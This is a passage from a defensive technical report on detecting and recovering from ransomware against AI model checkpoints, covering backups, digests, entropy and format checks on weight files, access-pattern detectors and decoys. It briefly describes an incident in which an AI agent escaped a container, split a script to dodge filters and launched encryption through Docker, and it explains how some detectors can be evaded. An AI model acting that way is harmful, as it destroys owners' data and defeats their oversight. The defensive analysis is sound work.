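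The owner has to plan thinning and locks together, because a locked checkpoint can't be deleted early. On the schedule that thins after a week, most checkpoints would get a seven-day lock when the storage receives them, and one each day would get a 30-day lock. The short locks could run out while the owner is still dealing with an attack, since 45% of the victims in the Sophos survey took more than a week to recover. Object Lock also allows a legal hold, which protects a file until someone removes the hold. Placing holds on all surviving checkpoints should be one of the first steps after an alert.

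Very old copies can leave out the optimizer state, which is needed only to resume training. Saving the 140 GB of weights once a week for a year takes 7.3 TB and costs less than $150 a month. The owner can then restore the weights even if nobody notices an alteration for months.

Another way to save space is to store only what changed between checkpoints. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, compared consecutive checkpoints of a 6.74-billion-parameter model bit by bit, writing a 0 where the bits matched and a 1 where they differed. Consecutive checkpoints are similar, so the result contains many zeros and compresses well. For later checkpoints, compression shrank this result to as little as 38% of its original size.

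That result covers only 16-bit weights, which are a seventh of the running example's checkpoint. Shrinking them from 140 GB to 53 GB would reduce the whole checkpoint by just 9%, to 893 GB. The optimizer state probably wouldn't shrink as much, because it consists of 32-bit numbers whose last digits change almost unpredictably from step to step. If it did, storing one full checkpoint a day and only the differences for the rest would cut the 30-day total from 353 TB to 152 TB.

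Storing differences also makes recovery more fragile. To rebuild the last checkpoint of the day, the owner needs that day's full copy and all 11 differences after it. If the first difference is damaged, the other ten are useless, and the recovery point moves back by most of a day. Thinning saves more space and leaves every remaining copy usable on its own, so it makes sense to thin first.

### Digests and a behavioural baseline

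After an attack, the owner has to work out which surviving copies are intact. Digests and signatures help only if the owner made them before the attack and kept them out of the attacker's reach.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model of the same name, trained on computers spread around the world. The training computers publish a SHA-256 digest with each checkpoint, and any computer that downloads the checkpoint recalculates the digest and discards the file if the two differ. This works well to ensure that everyone is using the right weights, but it wouldn't reveal an intruder on the training computers who altered a checkpoint before its digest was calculated.

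Storing digests where the training cluster can't write to them protects checkpoints whose digests are already there. An intruder who arrives on Tuesday can't change Monday's checkpoint without causing a mismatch with its stored digest. This doesn't help if a file is altered before its digest is computed, because the digest will match the altered file. Min and Kwak warn that attackers may also tamper with the channel that publishes the digests or the script that checks them. The bunker account should therefore hold the digests, the public key for checking signatures, and a copy of the checking script, all under the same kind of lock as the checkpoints. The private signing key should never be on the training cluster.

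Scality recommends regularly checking backups against their digests, and claims that testing 0.1% to 1% of the files each month gives extremely high confidence of detecting tampering. That is true only if the attacker has altered many files. If an attacker alters all 64 files in one checkpoint, a 1% sample has about a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 0.1% sample has about a 6% chance. If the attacker alters a single file, the chances are 1% and 0.1%. A team with 105 TB of checkpoints doesn't need to sample, because reading every file at 1 GB per second takes about 29 hours.

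A digest can't show whether the model behaved properly when the owner saved it. For that, the owner needs a behavioural baseline, a record of how the trusted model responds to a golden dataset of chosen inputs. Min and Kwak propose recording it before any attack, or taking it from a version the owner has verified.

A good time to record the baseline is when the owner approves a model for release. The owner should record it on a machine outside the training cluster. Min and Kwak propose updating the golden dataset with each approved change to the model and keeping a version for each release. The old versions matter because the owner may have to restore an old model, and comparing it with the newest baseline would flag every legitimate change made since. These files are tiny compared with the weights, so the owner can keep them all. They should not be readable from the training cluster, because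 an intruder could then adjust an altered model until it passed the test.

Checkpoints from an unfinished run are harder to check, because the model is supposed to change between them. The owner could record a short baseline for the one checkpoint from each day that it keeps longest, which would at least show when an unexpected change first appeared.

Scality also recommends that teams practice recovery every quarter by restoring models from backup and checking that they behave correctly. This exercise would reveal a missing tokenizer or an expired password while the original system is still running.

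## Can the contents of a weight file show that it is being encrypted?

The contents of a weight file can often show that it is being encrypted. Most content-based detectors measure the entropy of a file's bytes, which works on model weights if ransomware encrypts most of the file, but works badly if it encrypts only 1% of a very large file. A check that reads the bytes as numbers should catch even such light encryption in the common 16-bit and 32-bit formats, although so far only calculations support this.

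### What a weight looks like on disk

Entropy detection relies on ordinary files being predictable. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* reports that even with a tenth of its bytes encrypted, a typical text file scores only 5.24 bits per byte, while an MP4 video scores 7.97. Ciphertext scores almost 8, so a detector can easily tell it from text but not from video, because compression has already removed most of the video's predictability.

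Weights fall between the two. Many models store them in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent gives the rough size of the number and the mantissa gives its digits:

$$\text{weight} = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}$$

For example, 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent field contains 121. The field for 0.03 also contains 121, and the field for 0.01 contains 120. Most weights in a language model are small numbers of similar size, so the same few exponents keep recurring. The signs and mantissas look almost random.

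*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that the eight-bit exponent of a 16-bit weight carries about 2.6 bits of information. Only about 40 of its 256 possible values appeared. The sign adds one bit and the mantissa almost seven, so the whole weight carries about 10.6 bits. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) got the same total, with exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three language models. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models and found exponent entropies of 2.69 to 3.35 bits.

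Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits, close to what researchers measure in real models. This pattern therefore doesn't depend on anything unusual about training, and a defender can expect it in future BF16 models unless their weights are spread over a much wider range of sizes.

### From bits per weight to bits per byte

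A two-byte weight that holds 10.6 bits of information averages 5.3 bits per byte. An ordinary entropy detector would report a higher figure because it counts all the bytes together, regardless of which half of a weight each came from.

One byte of a BF16 weight holds the sign and the first seven exponent bits, and the other holds the last exponent bit and the mantissa. For weights that follow a bell curve, the first byte has an entropy of about 2.6 bits and the second almost 8. Measuring both bytes together gives about 6.2 bits per byte, more than their average, because the nearly random second bytes partly hide the pattern in the first. Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024) had the same problem when compressing models, and got better compression in *ZipNN* by separating the exponents from the other bits first.

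The table compares the main formats. The pooled figures for BF16 and 32-bit weights are calculated for weights that follow a bell curve, and the others are estimated from published compression results.

| Format | Bits stored per weight | Information per weight | Pooled entropy per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | About 10.6 bits | About 6.2 bits |
| Full precision (FP32) | 32 | About 26.6 bits | About 7.35 bits |
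| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 8 | About 7 bits | About 7 bits |
| 8-bit integers with scaling | 8 | About 6.2 to 7.3 bits | About 6.2 to 7.3 bits |
| 4-bit integers with scaling | 4 | About 3.1 to 3.6 bits | About 6.2 to 7.3 bits |

Full-precision (32-bit) weights score higher than BF16 because they have the same number of exponent bits (eight) but more mantissa bits (23), so a larger share of the file looks random. Most of the running example's checkpoint consists of 32-bit numbers, so its score should be closer to 7.35 than to 6.2. The older 16-bit format, FP16, also looks more random than BF16. *Huff-LLM* (2025) notes that FP16 compresses less well because it has fewer exponent bits.

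FP8 has only four exponent bits, and the weights use them more fully. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports shrinking FP8 language models by only 9.8% to 14.8% without losing information.

For weights stored as integers, *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two popular methods that give each block of weights its own scale. The files were only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as their information content required. Files in simpler 4-bit formats were 6 to 10 times as large as necessary. But a 4-bit number that carries less than 0.7 bits of information must nearly always take the same value, so such a file would probably make a poor model.

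Compressing checkpoints makes encryption harder to detect by entropy, because a good compressor removes the redundancy that distinguishes weights from ciphertext. An owner who stores compressed checkpoints has to decompress them before checking their contents, or rely on digests.

### What partial encryption does to the score

*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* treats a partly encrypted file as a mixture. If ransomware encrypts a share α of the file, the proportion of each byte value *b* becomes

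$$P_{\text{mix}}(b) = \frac{\alpha}{256} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{orig}}(b)$$

A partly encrypted file contains ciphertext, in which all 256 byte values are equally common, and the remaining original data. The effect of encryption on entropy depends heavily on the file type. Encrypting each additional tenth of the file raised the entropy of old-style Excel files (XLS) by about 0.35 bits per byte, but that of MP4 files by only 0.0036.

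By the same formula, encrypting the first tenth of a BF16 weight file raises its score by about 0.26 bits, from 6.2 to a little under 6.5. Encrypting half of the file raises the score to about 7.35, the same as that of an unencrypted full-precision file. The match is exact in this simple model because both files are three-quarters random bytes and one-quarter predictable ones. A detector can't distinguish the two files by byte frequencies unless it is given their number formats.

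Ransomware may encrypt far less than a tenth of a file. *Rhea* (Kim, Hong and Mannan, 2026) describes the pattern that Black Basta used on files larger than 1 GB. It encrypted the first 5,000 bytes, then repeatedly encrypted 64 bytes and skipped 6,336, which covers 1% of the file. Black Basta may have changed the pattern since, because *Black Basta Buster* (SRLabs, 2024) reports that the group altered its encryption routine in December 2023. Model files are often larger than 1 GB, so they are the kind of file where attackers gain most from such a pattern.

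Encrypting 1% of a BF16 weight file raises its entropy by only about 0.026 bits per byte, much less than the ordinary differences between models. Parts of the same model also differ. Bravo and colleagues compared 256 KB chunks from the largest tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) and found that some had nearly identical exponent patterns while others had very different ones. A single alarm threshold for all weight files would therefore miss the attack or raise constant false alarms.

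A detector could notice such a small rise if it had recorded the file's exact entropy beforehand, since a file of many gigabytes has almost no sampling noise. For a finished model, though, a digest is a better way to detect the change. Entropy would be more useful for new checkpoints, which have no earlier digest to compare against. But the exponent pattern drifts during training, as Bravo and colleagues also found, and this drift could easily hide a difference of 0.026 bits.

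### A bound on the histogram, and a detector that works in chunks

*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* also gives a limit on how different a partly encrypted file can look from pure ciphertext. It measures the difference with KL divergence, which in this case is simply the file's shortfall from 8 bits of entropy per byte:

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{mix}} \parallel U) \le \frac{256}{\ln 2}\,c^2\,(1-\alpha)^2$$

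*U* is the even distribution of bytes in ciphertext. The constant *c*² measures how uneven the original file's bytes are. It is the sum of the squared differences between each byte value's proportion and 1/256. It is 0.179 for XLS files, 0.058 for text and 0.00025 for MP4. For BF16 weights that follow a bell curve, it is about 0.05, so by this measure they are nearly as uneven as text.

If an alarm goes off when the shortfall is below 0.01 bits, the bound guarantees an alarm once ransomware has encrypted about 98% of a BF16 weight file or about 67% of an MP4 file. The paper instead states its guarantee for a detector that reacts when the shortfall is large, which is odd because a large shortfall is a sign that the file is intact. In either form, the bound doesn't help detect light encryption. With 1% of a BF16 weight file encrypted, it limits the shortfall to about 18 bits, but the shortfall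 can't exceed 8 bits anyway.

The paper's practical detector works better than its bound. It cuts each file into chunks of 10,240 bytes, turns each chunk's byte counts into a small image, and uses a neural network to classify whether the chunk contains ciphertext. It flags the file if enough chunks look encrypted. The detector was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a network that classified whole files and was trained only on untouched and fully encrypted examples. Adding partly encrypted examples to the whole-file training raised accuracy only to 84.4%, so cutting files into chunks helped.

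Chunks help most when the encryption is concentrated in a few places. Black Basta's large-file pattern spreads it evenly, so each 10,240-byte chunk would contain only one or two encrypted pieces and be about 1% ciphertext. At 10% encryption, the lowest level tested, accuracy on DOCX files fell to 73.5%. The paper calls such light encryption unlikely in practice because many files would remain partly usable. Model weights may not, because even a little ciphertext puts absurd values into the model. Half of all random BF16 bit patterns represent numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, and some are as large as 10³⁸.

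Measuring entropy in smaller chunks doesn't solve the problem. A 64-byte chunk can contain at most 64 different byte values, so its measured entropy can't exceed 6 bits per byte, even if it is fully encrypted. A large, unencrypted BF16 file has a higher measured entropy than that.

### Checking whether a file still obeys its format

*Rhea*, a detection system, avoids this problem by checking whether a file still follows the rules of its format. For example, text normally has to follow the UTF-8 encoding standard, which forbids many byte sequences. Even a short piece of ciphertext will break those rules.

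Rhea protects virtual machines but runs its detector outside them, so ransomware that takes full control of a machine still can't switch the detector off. This assumes that the attacker can't break out of the virtual machine. JADEPUFFER's agent did break out of a container, but containers are usually easier to break out of than virtual machines.

At quiet times, such as overnight, Rhea copies the parts of the disk that have changed to a cloud server. The server compares them with the previous version and runs a statistical test to find stretches that look random. It then identifies the files containing those stretches and checks each one with a program written for its format. The ZIP checker, for example, compares the archive's index with its contents and decompresses the files inside before checking them, so it doesn't misclassify compressed data as ciphertext.

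In a small test with ten files, the statistical stage found all 80 disk blocks encrypted by a simulated attack but also flagged 32,957 untouched blocks. The format checkers ruled out all the false alarms. Kim and colleagues then tested 1,303 text, ZIP, DOCX and PDF files, encrypting pieces of 64 to 512 bytes with gaps of 128 bytes between them. Rhea detected the encryption almost perfectly, while entropy-based methods did much worse as the pieces became smaller. Even when the simulator encrypted only one byte at a time, Rhea detected every ZIP, DOCX and PDF file and 95% of the text files. It made no errors on files encrypted by 78 samples of real ransomware, though all of those files were text.

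Kim and colleagues did not test any model formats, and results on them would probably be weaker. Almost any sequence of bits is a valid BF16 number, so a syntax check would not detect ciphertext in the middle of a tensor. In a safetensors file, only the header at the start has strict syntax. It lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and a checker can confirm that the header is readable and consistent with the file's size. This would catch ransomware that encrypts the first 5,000 bytes, but not ransomware that starts after the header.

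Rhea has the same difficulty with images, audio and video, and deals with it by checking each file's SHA-256 digest against a list of trusted files. This would also work for a published model, but a new checkpoint won't be on any list. PyTorch's current checkpoint format, a kind of ZIP archive, offers a partial solution because it normally includes a checksum, a simple digest, for each part. Ransomware that encrypts a tensor without updating its checksum leaves a mismatch. However, an attacker can recalculate the checksum, so it can't replace a signature.

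Speed would also be a problem. The prototype took about 27 seconds to process 34.5 MB of disk writes on a cluster of five desktop computers. At that rate, the running example's 140 GB of weights would take about 30 hours. A faster version is surely possible, but a nightly check would still find most attacks after they had finished. The check could be more useful for deciding which backups are clean, because Cohesity found that some backup jobs report success after saving encrypted files.

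### Checking whether the numbers are plausible

Trained weights follow statistical patterns, though not a strict syntax. Given the number format, a checker can extract the exponents and test whether they are ones normally found in the model.

Suppose the weights use 40 of the 256 possible exponents, as both Zhang and colleagues and Hershcovitch and colleagues found. Ciphertext is equally likely to produce any of the 256, so a single encrypted value has a 40/256 chance, about 16%, of looking normal. One of Black Basta's 64-byte pieces covers 32 BF16 values. The chance that all of them look normal is

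$$\left(\frac{40}{256}\right)^{32} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-26}$$

The checker would almost never pass 64 bytes of ciphertext, even though 64 bytes are far too few for an entropy test. This is a calculation that has not been tested in a detector. It estimates the chance of missing ciphertext, but not how often the checker would raise a false alarm on healthy weights.

False alarms should be rare if the owner records the usual exponents separately for each tensor. A new checkpoint might contain a few weights with unfamiliar exponents, so one such weight shouldn't trigger an alarm. In an encrypted piece, an average of 27 of the 32 values would have unfamiliar exponents. If the checker raises an alarm only when at least nine do, its chance of missing the piece is about 10⁻¹³. The 64-byte windows it examines may not line up with the encrypted pieces, but a 15 GB file with 1% of its bytes encrypted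 contains more than two million pieces, and the checker has to find only a few.

A checker wouldn't need to read the whole file. After the first 5,000 bytes, any 6,500-byte stretch of a file encrypted with this pattern contains at least one complete encrypted piece. The checker could read the start of each file and a few stretches from elsewhere within moments, whereas calculating a digest means reading every byte. Sampling would work less well against ransomware that encrypts only one small region.

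The check also resists one trick that defeats entropy detectors. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker can rewrite ciphertext in Base64, which uses only 64 printable characters and so lowers the entropy to 6 bits per byte. Untouched BF16 weights have about the same entropy, so the change would be hard to see in the pooled score. But when a letter of the alphabet lands in the byte that holds most of the exponent, the weight's magnitude becomes at least 8, which would stand out among ordinary weights. Ransomware designed around the number format could still evade the check by scrambling only the signs and mantissas and leaving the exponents alone.

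For full-precision weights, a 64-byte piece covers only 16 values, so the chance that ciphertext passes rises, but only to about 10⁻¹³. Some models are even easier to check. Hershcovitch and colleagues describe "clean" models, including the popular Whisper and RoBERTa, in which rounding after training has left many bits at zero. In ciphertext, those bits would be a random mix of zeros and ones. Further training of a clean model usually removes this pattern of zeros.

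The exponent check fails for dense low-bit formats. FP8 has only 16 possible exponents, and a large tensor scaled to fill the range will probably use all of them, so every encrypted value looks normal. Integer formats have no exponent, and a 4-bit model is likely to use all 16 possible values. This is a serious gap because ENCFORGE's target list includes GGUF, which people often use for low-bit models.

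Low-bit weights still use some values more often than others. By the estimates in the table, their bytes have about 0.7 to 1.8 bits less entropy than the 8 bits per byte of ciphertext. A checker that had recorded how common each byte value is in a particular tensor could estimate whether a 64-byte piece more likely came from that tensor or from ciphertext. Over 64 bytes, the difference adds up to about 45 to 120 bits of evidence, which in principle is more than enough to tell them apart. That figure assumes neighbouring bytes are independent and the recorded counts are still accurate, and a test on real low-bit files would have to confirm both.

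## Can file access patterns or the model's behaviour give an earlier warning?

File access patterns can reveal ransomware within seconds of the first encrypted write, much sooner than a nightly check of file contents. But the recent detectors described below were not tested on AI systems, where saving a checkpoint can look a lot like an attack. The model's answers are a poor way to detect encryption, because a model in memory can keep working while ransomware encrypts its file on disk. In the ENCFORGE attack, the clearest early sign was a web application sending commands to Docker, which began more than five minutes before the encryption command ran.

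### A rule based on order and entropy

Min and Kwak propose a detection rule, Algorithm 2, that monitors reads and writes to a model file. It keeps the most recent events in a sliding window, a list of fixed length. Each new event enters the window and the oldest one drops out. The algorithm then calculates two numbers:

$$R_{\text{seq}} = \frac{\text{sequential events in the window}}{\text{all events in the window}} \qquad H_{\text{avg}} = \text{average entropy of the writes in the window}$$

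If the share of sequential accesses is below one threshold and the average entropy is above another, the algorithm raises an alert, suspends writes to the file and isolates it. The idea is that ordinary programs access a model file in order, while intermittent encryption skips between parts of it and writes ciphertext.

Suppose the window holds six events and the thresholds are 0.5 for the sequential share and 7.5 bits per byte for entropy. An event counts as sequential if it starts where the previous one ended. A training job has just saved a file of 32-bit numbers in order, 1 MB at a time. The file's entropy is about 7.35 bits per byte. Ransomware then starts on the same file, encrypting 1 MB out of every 10.

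| Latest event | Sequential share | Average entropy of writes | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last write of the normal save | 6/6 = 1.00 | 7.35 | No |
| Read 1 MB at the start of the file | 5/6 = 0.83 | 7.35 | No |
| Write 1 MB of ciphertext there | 4/6 = 0.67 | 7.48 | No |
| Read 1 MB at the 10 MB mark | 3/6 = 0.50 | 7.51 | No |
| Write 1 MB of ciphertext there | 2/6 = 0.33 | 7.68 | Yes |

The alert comes after 2 MB of ciphertext. A few scattered writes are normal, so a practical window would need to be much longer, which would delay the alert.

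The numbers in this example are invented, because Min and Kwak give no window length or thresholds. They don't run the algorithm in any of their experiments. They say it would give a warning significantly earlier than conventional methods, but they base this on a table they call a conceptual comparison. They also describe a score for deviation from a baseline of normal behaviour, but the printed algorithm doesn't calculate it.

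The printed version also needs some repair before anyone can use it. It applies the test before the window is full, so the first high-entropy write could set off an alert simply because no event came before it. If the window contains only reads, there is no average entropy to calculate.

Choosing the entropy threshold is harder. A threshold of 7.5 separates 32-bit weights from ciphertext, but compressed checkpoints score above it, so for these the rule has to rely on the order of events alone. It would also miss the 64-byte pieces that Black Basta encrypts. If they are written separately, they are too short to score as high as ordinary 16-bit weights, and if the operating system combines them into larger writes, each write consists mostly of unencrypted weights.

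### What a checkpoint save looks like

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements from a 63-server cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster saved 523 checkpoints in 55 days, usually about 2.2 hours apart. Each save wrote about 1,295 GB in an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, mostly in requests of about 1 MB. Between saves, traffic to the shared storage fell almost to zero. A detector that looked only for sudden, large writes of high-entropy data would raise a false alarm at each save, or nine or ten times a day.

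The order of writes can distinguish a checkpoint save from an attack when each program writes its own file from start to end. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus language model on the Alps supercomputer, describes checkpoints as large, sequential writes that continue in the background while training goes on. In a window that covers one such file, the share of sequential writes would be close to 1, compared with close to 0 for encryption that skips through the file.

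This stops working if the window mixes events from many files. In 87.9% of the save bursts that Lablup analyzed, at least 50 servers were writing at once. If 50 servers send equal numbers of writes and these arrive in random order, only about one write in 50 follows another from the same server. The sequential share would then be about 2%, even if every server wrote its own file in order. Only the entropy threshold would prevent a false alarm at every save, so the detector needs a separate window for each file.

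Normal checkpoint writes may not look sequential, even within a single file. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model on four processors produced 132 files per save, and that checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model contained many pieces of 5 MB or less. In one layout the paper tests, every process writes to a different part of the same file. Some software also submits many writes without waiting for each to finish, so they can reach the disk out of order. An owner would have to measure the sequential share of normal saves before choosing a threshold, and again after changing the checkpointing software.

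Ransomware can also write in order. In the data behind *DEFEAT*, about 31% of ransomware variants put the ciphertext in a separate output file, which a program can write from start to end. Ransomware that overwrites the original can read a long stretch, encrypt it in memory and write it back, so nearly every read or write starts where the previous one ended. It can still save time by encrypting only the beginning of each file. Algorithm 2 requires both scattered access and high entropy, so an attacker can evade it by avoiding either one.

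A better clue is that a save normally creates new files, while ransomware has to change or delete old ones. An alarm for any change to a finished checkpoint, including deletion, would work regardless of the order or entropy of the writes. The main false alarms would come from scripts that delete old checkpoints and tools that convert them to another format, and the owner can run both under a separate account to tell them apart from an attack. If the storage blocks changes to old checkpoints, it can raise the alarm on each blocked attempt, before that file is damaged.

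The timing of writes could also give an earlier warning. In the longest phase of the training run that Lablup studied, the interval between saves had a median of 133.5 minutes and a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes, so a burst of writes 40 minutes after the last save would have been very unusual. But the interval changed to 199 minutes and then 81.5 minutes in later phases, so a detector that relied on a fixed timetable would have raised false alarms. The training program could send the detector a signal before each save, although an intruder who controls the training machine could send the same signal.

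### Detectors that researchers have tested

Three detectors with published test results monitor different parts of a computer system. *DEFEAT* (September 2026) records file events inside Windows and groups all the events that concern each user file. About 44% of the ransomware families in its data use several file identifiers to encrypt a single file. InfinityCrypt, for example, reads the original under one identifier, writes the ciphertext under another and then deletes the original, so neither identifier looks suspicious alone. The detector turns each group into a graph showing which kinds of event follow which, and a neural network helps to sort similar graphs into clusters. An analyst can label a whole cluster as ransomware or harmless after inspecting a few examples.

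*A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (Hatungimana, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system that monitors the network traffic between a user's computer and a shared Windows folder. The system first looks for ransom notes, which are often the same length each time a given ransomware family writes one. If it finds none, a machine-learning model examines how many files the user's computer has read, created, changed and closed.

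The earliest of the three, *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos, 2024), detects ransomware from reads and writes to numbered disk locations rather than to files. Its method calculates 79 features, including entropy, location and request size, from every few seconds of disk activity. A set of decision trees then classifies that period as ransomware or normal work.

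| | *DEFEAT* | Hatungimana and colleagues | Reategui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware tested | 67 families | 22 families | 8 Windows and 6 Linux strains, plus an emulator |
| Normal activity tested | Windows desktop programs, including encryption and compression tools | 15 kinds of copying, deleting, compressing and encrypting | File conversion, compression and databases |
| Ransomware missed | 1.5% of suspicious event groups | 0.1% | 0% to 19% on Windows, depending on the strain |
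| False alarms | 28.4% of suspicious event groups | 0.4% | Typically 0.5% or less, but up to 79% on an unfamiliar database |
| Earliest alert | After the first file, in principle | After 36% of LockBit's run; for four families, only at the end | Within 5.2 seconds |

*DEFEAT* reports a headline false-alarm rate of 0.53%, based on 272 errors across 51,048 groups of harmless events. A simple filter had already dismissed about 50,000 of those groups because they didn't include a write together with a read, deletion or renaming. Among the 956 groups that passed the filter, the same 272 errors give a rate of about 28%. This higher rate is more relevant to an AI system because a program that saves a checkpoint under a temporary name and then renames it would also pass the filter.

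The paper's main result is 99.2% accuracy, compared with about 92% for three older detectors. The test set supposedly combines previously unseen ransomware with most of the main dataset, but the unseen ransomware alone accounts for 118,889 of its 118,890 event groups. If the test set was almost entirely ransomware, we can learn very little about false alarms from the 99.2% figure. In a separate test, the researchers inserted dummy events and shuffled the real ones, and 93.9% of classifications were still correct.

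Hatungimana and colleagues understate their errors. Their text gives a false-alarm rate of 0.004% and no missed ransomware, but their results list the false-alarm rate as the fraction 0.004 and the missed-ransomware rate as 0.001, or 0.4% and 0.1%. The overall accuracy of 99.6% fits the higher figures. About three-quarters of their samples of normal activity came from one task, encrypting files with WinZip, so the test was less varied than its list of 15 tasks suggests.

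### How much is lost before the alert

The file-sharing test used a folder of 200 files. If LockBit encrypts files at a steady rate, an alert 36% of the way through its run would come after it had encrypted about 72 files. For Ako, Coronavirus, NetWalker and AvosLocker, the alert would come after the attack had finished.

*DEFEAT* can in principle identify ransomware as soon as it finishes encrypting its first file. Losing one file from a folder of office documents is a small loss, but losing one of the 64 parts of the running example's checkpoint leaves the whole checkpoint incomplete. If all 140 GB of weights are in one file, the alert comes after the whole model is lost. The early alert is still theoretical, because only the event recording ran live. The researchers analyzed the logs afterwards, which took almost four hours for the full dataset.

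The disk-level detector is the fastest because it doesn't have to wait for a file to be finished. Ransomware working at 1 GB per second can encrypt 5.2 GB in the 5.2 seconds before the alert. If it encrypts a tenth of each file, it would need 14 seconds to get through the running example's weights, so the alert would come a little over a third of the way through. That alert would do little for the model under attack but could save other models on the same storage. The detector did worst on LockBit, missing 19% of its activity, because LockBit encrypts only the first 4 KB of each file. A strain like that could damage all 64 parts of a checkpoint almost at once.

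### Would they work on an AI system?

None of the three papers reports a test on AI training or on a server that runs models. The best available hint of what might happen comes from the database tests by Reategui and colleagues. Their detector did well on a compression program that was not in its training data, because the data included similar programs. On PostgreSQL, a common database, it wrongly flagged up to 79% of the activity. Adding training examples from another database, MySQL, reduced false alarms on MySQL to below 1%, but the rate on PostgreSQL was still 31% to 55%.

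The detector might raise false alarms on checkpoint saves as rarely as it did on the compression program (0.5% of 5-second periods) or as often as it did on PostgreSQL (79%). At the pace Lablup measured, a cluster makes about 9.5 saves a day. An 18-second save covers roughly four periods, which makes 38 periods a day. The lower rate would produce a false alarm about every five days, and the higher rate would produce one during almost every save. The obvious remedy is to record a few weeks of normal saves and add them to the training data before turning on any automatic response.

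Disk encryption makes the problem worse, because all data reaching an encrypted disk looks like ciphertext. When trained on unencrypted disks with a common Linux file system, the detector wrongly flagged 59% of normal activity on encrypted disks and missed 30% of the ransomware. In another setup, a detector trained on encrypted disks missed 99% of the ransomware. Wider training data helped in some cases, but owners who encrypt their disks can't rely on published error rates.

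The detectors also differ in how well they would work against an attack like JADEPUFFER's. *DEFEAT* assumes that the intruder can't interfere with the core of the operating system, but JADEPUFFER's agent built a way to take over the whole machine. *DEFEAT* also records Windows events, whereas the copy of ENCFORGE that Clark analyzed was built for Linux. A detector in the storage system keeps running even if the intruder controls every machine that uses the storage. The network detector has the same advantage, but it reads a Windows file-sharing protocol, and Lablup's cluster used a different one, as do many other Linux clusters.

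### Decoy files

A decoy is a file that no legitimate program has any reason to change. If anything writes to it, renames it or deletes it, the owner can be fairly sure that something is wrong. Decoys need no entropy calculation and no model of normal traffic, so checkpoint saves won't set them off. *DEFEAT* describes earlier decoy systems as simple and effective, but warns that sophisticated ransomware can recognize or ignore the bait.

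For AI systems, a decoy could be a small file with a model extension such as .safetensors or .gguf, placed in each folder that holds real models. ENCFORGE selects files by extension, so it would probably encrypt the decoy too. An AI agent that examined the folder first might notice that the file was too small or never used, and skip it.

Adding more decoys reduces how much ransomware is likely to encrypt before it reaches one. Suppose it goes through a folder in random order. Seven decoys divide the 64 parts of a checkpoint into eight stretches of equal average length, so the ransomware encrypts an average of 64/8 = 8 real files before the first decoy. With a single decoy, the average is 32. That checkpoint would be damaged in both cases, but the alert could protect the others. Real ransomware often follows a fixed order, such as alphabetical, so it makes sense to give some decoys names that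 come first and others names that come last.

Decoys can also disrupt normal work. Backup programs and virus scanners read every file, so the alarm should respond only to changes. A training program that automatically loads the newest checkpoint might load a decoy, so the decoy should have a name that the program ignores.

### Signs outside the file system

Every method so far except refused writes works only after the ransomware starts changing files. An intruder usually has to take many steps before that, and some are easier to recognize than encryption. For example, Langflow never needs to control Docker, so Clark recommends an alert whenever it tries to. This alert doesn't require statistics or a record of normal traffic.

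The agent wrote its first script for controlling Docker at 12:07:01, and the version that launched the encryption at 12:12:28. An alert on the first script would have come more than five minutes before the encryption command, leaving plenty of time for software to cut off the Langflow server. The disk-level detector takes up to 5.2 seconds after encryption starts to raise an alert.

Clark also recommends an alert when Langflow launches other programs. This alert could come even earlier, because the agent used Langflow this way while exploring the machine. A request for a container with full privileges and access to the machine's entire disk is another strong sign. These actions are hard to disguise. The agent sent its first script one line at a time so that no single request would match a filter for known attack code, but it still had to ask Docker for a container.

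The rules have to fit each application, because some platforms create containers in normal operation. They also depend on how the intruder gets in. Someone who encrypts cloud files with a stolen key never touches Docker, so the useful sign would be an unusual series of requests in the cloud provider's logs. Clark's list includes the sudden appearance of many files with ENCFORGE's .locked extension, but those files are already encrypted by then, so that alert can only limit further damage.

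### The model's own behaviour

Min and Kwak suggest monitoring the model as well as its files. They propose comparing its behaviour with a baseline to detect gradual changes in its answers to the same inputs, slower responses or erratic processor use, changes in how often safety filters act, and answers that vary too much after tiny changes to the input. They haven't tested these signals as early warnings. They also claim negligible overhead because the checks run only after a recovery or a suspicious event, but this is inconsistent with their description of a module that constantly compares live inputs and outputs with the baseline.

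These signals are poorly suited to detecting file encryption. A server normally copies the weights into its processors' memory when it starts. If it then closes the file, ransomware can encrypt the copy on disk without changing the model's answers, and the damage appears only when the server next loads the model. Some programs keep the file open and read parts of it as needed, so their answers could change during the attack. However, ENCFORGE shuts down programs that have a target file open, so the first sign is an outage, which ordinary monitoring would report anyway.

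Slower responses and erratic processor use have many causes other than ransomware. On the cluster Lablup studied, processor use was normally above 99% but dipped briefly at every checkpoint save. The cluster had 17 recorded failures in 55 days. Lablup compared 751 measurements across ten processor failures and found that no single measurement stood out consistently. An alert based on performance alone would probably lead the owner to faulty hardware far more often than to ransomware.

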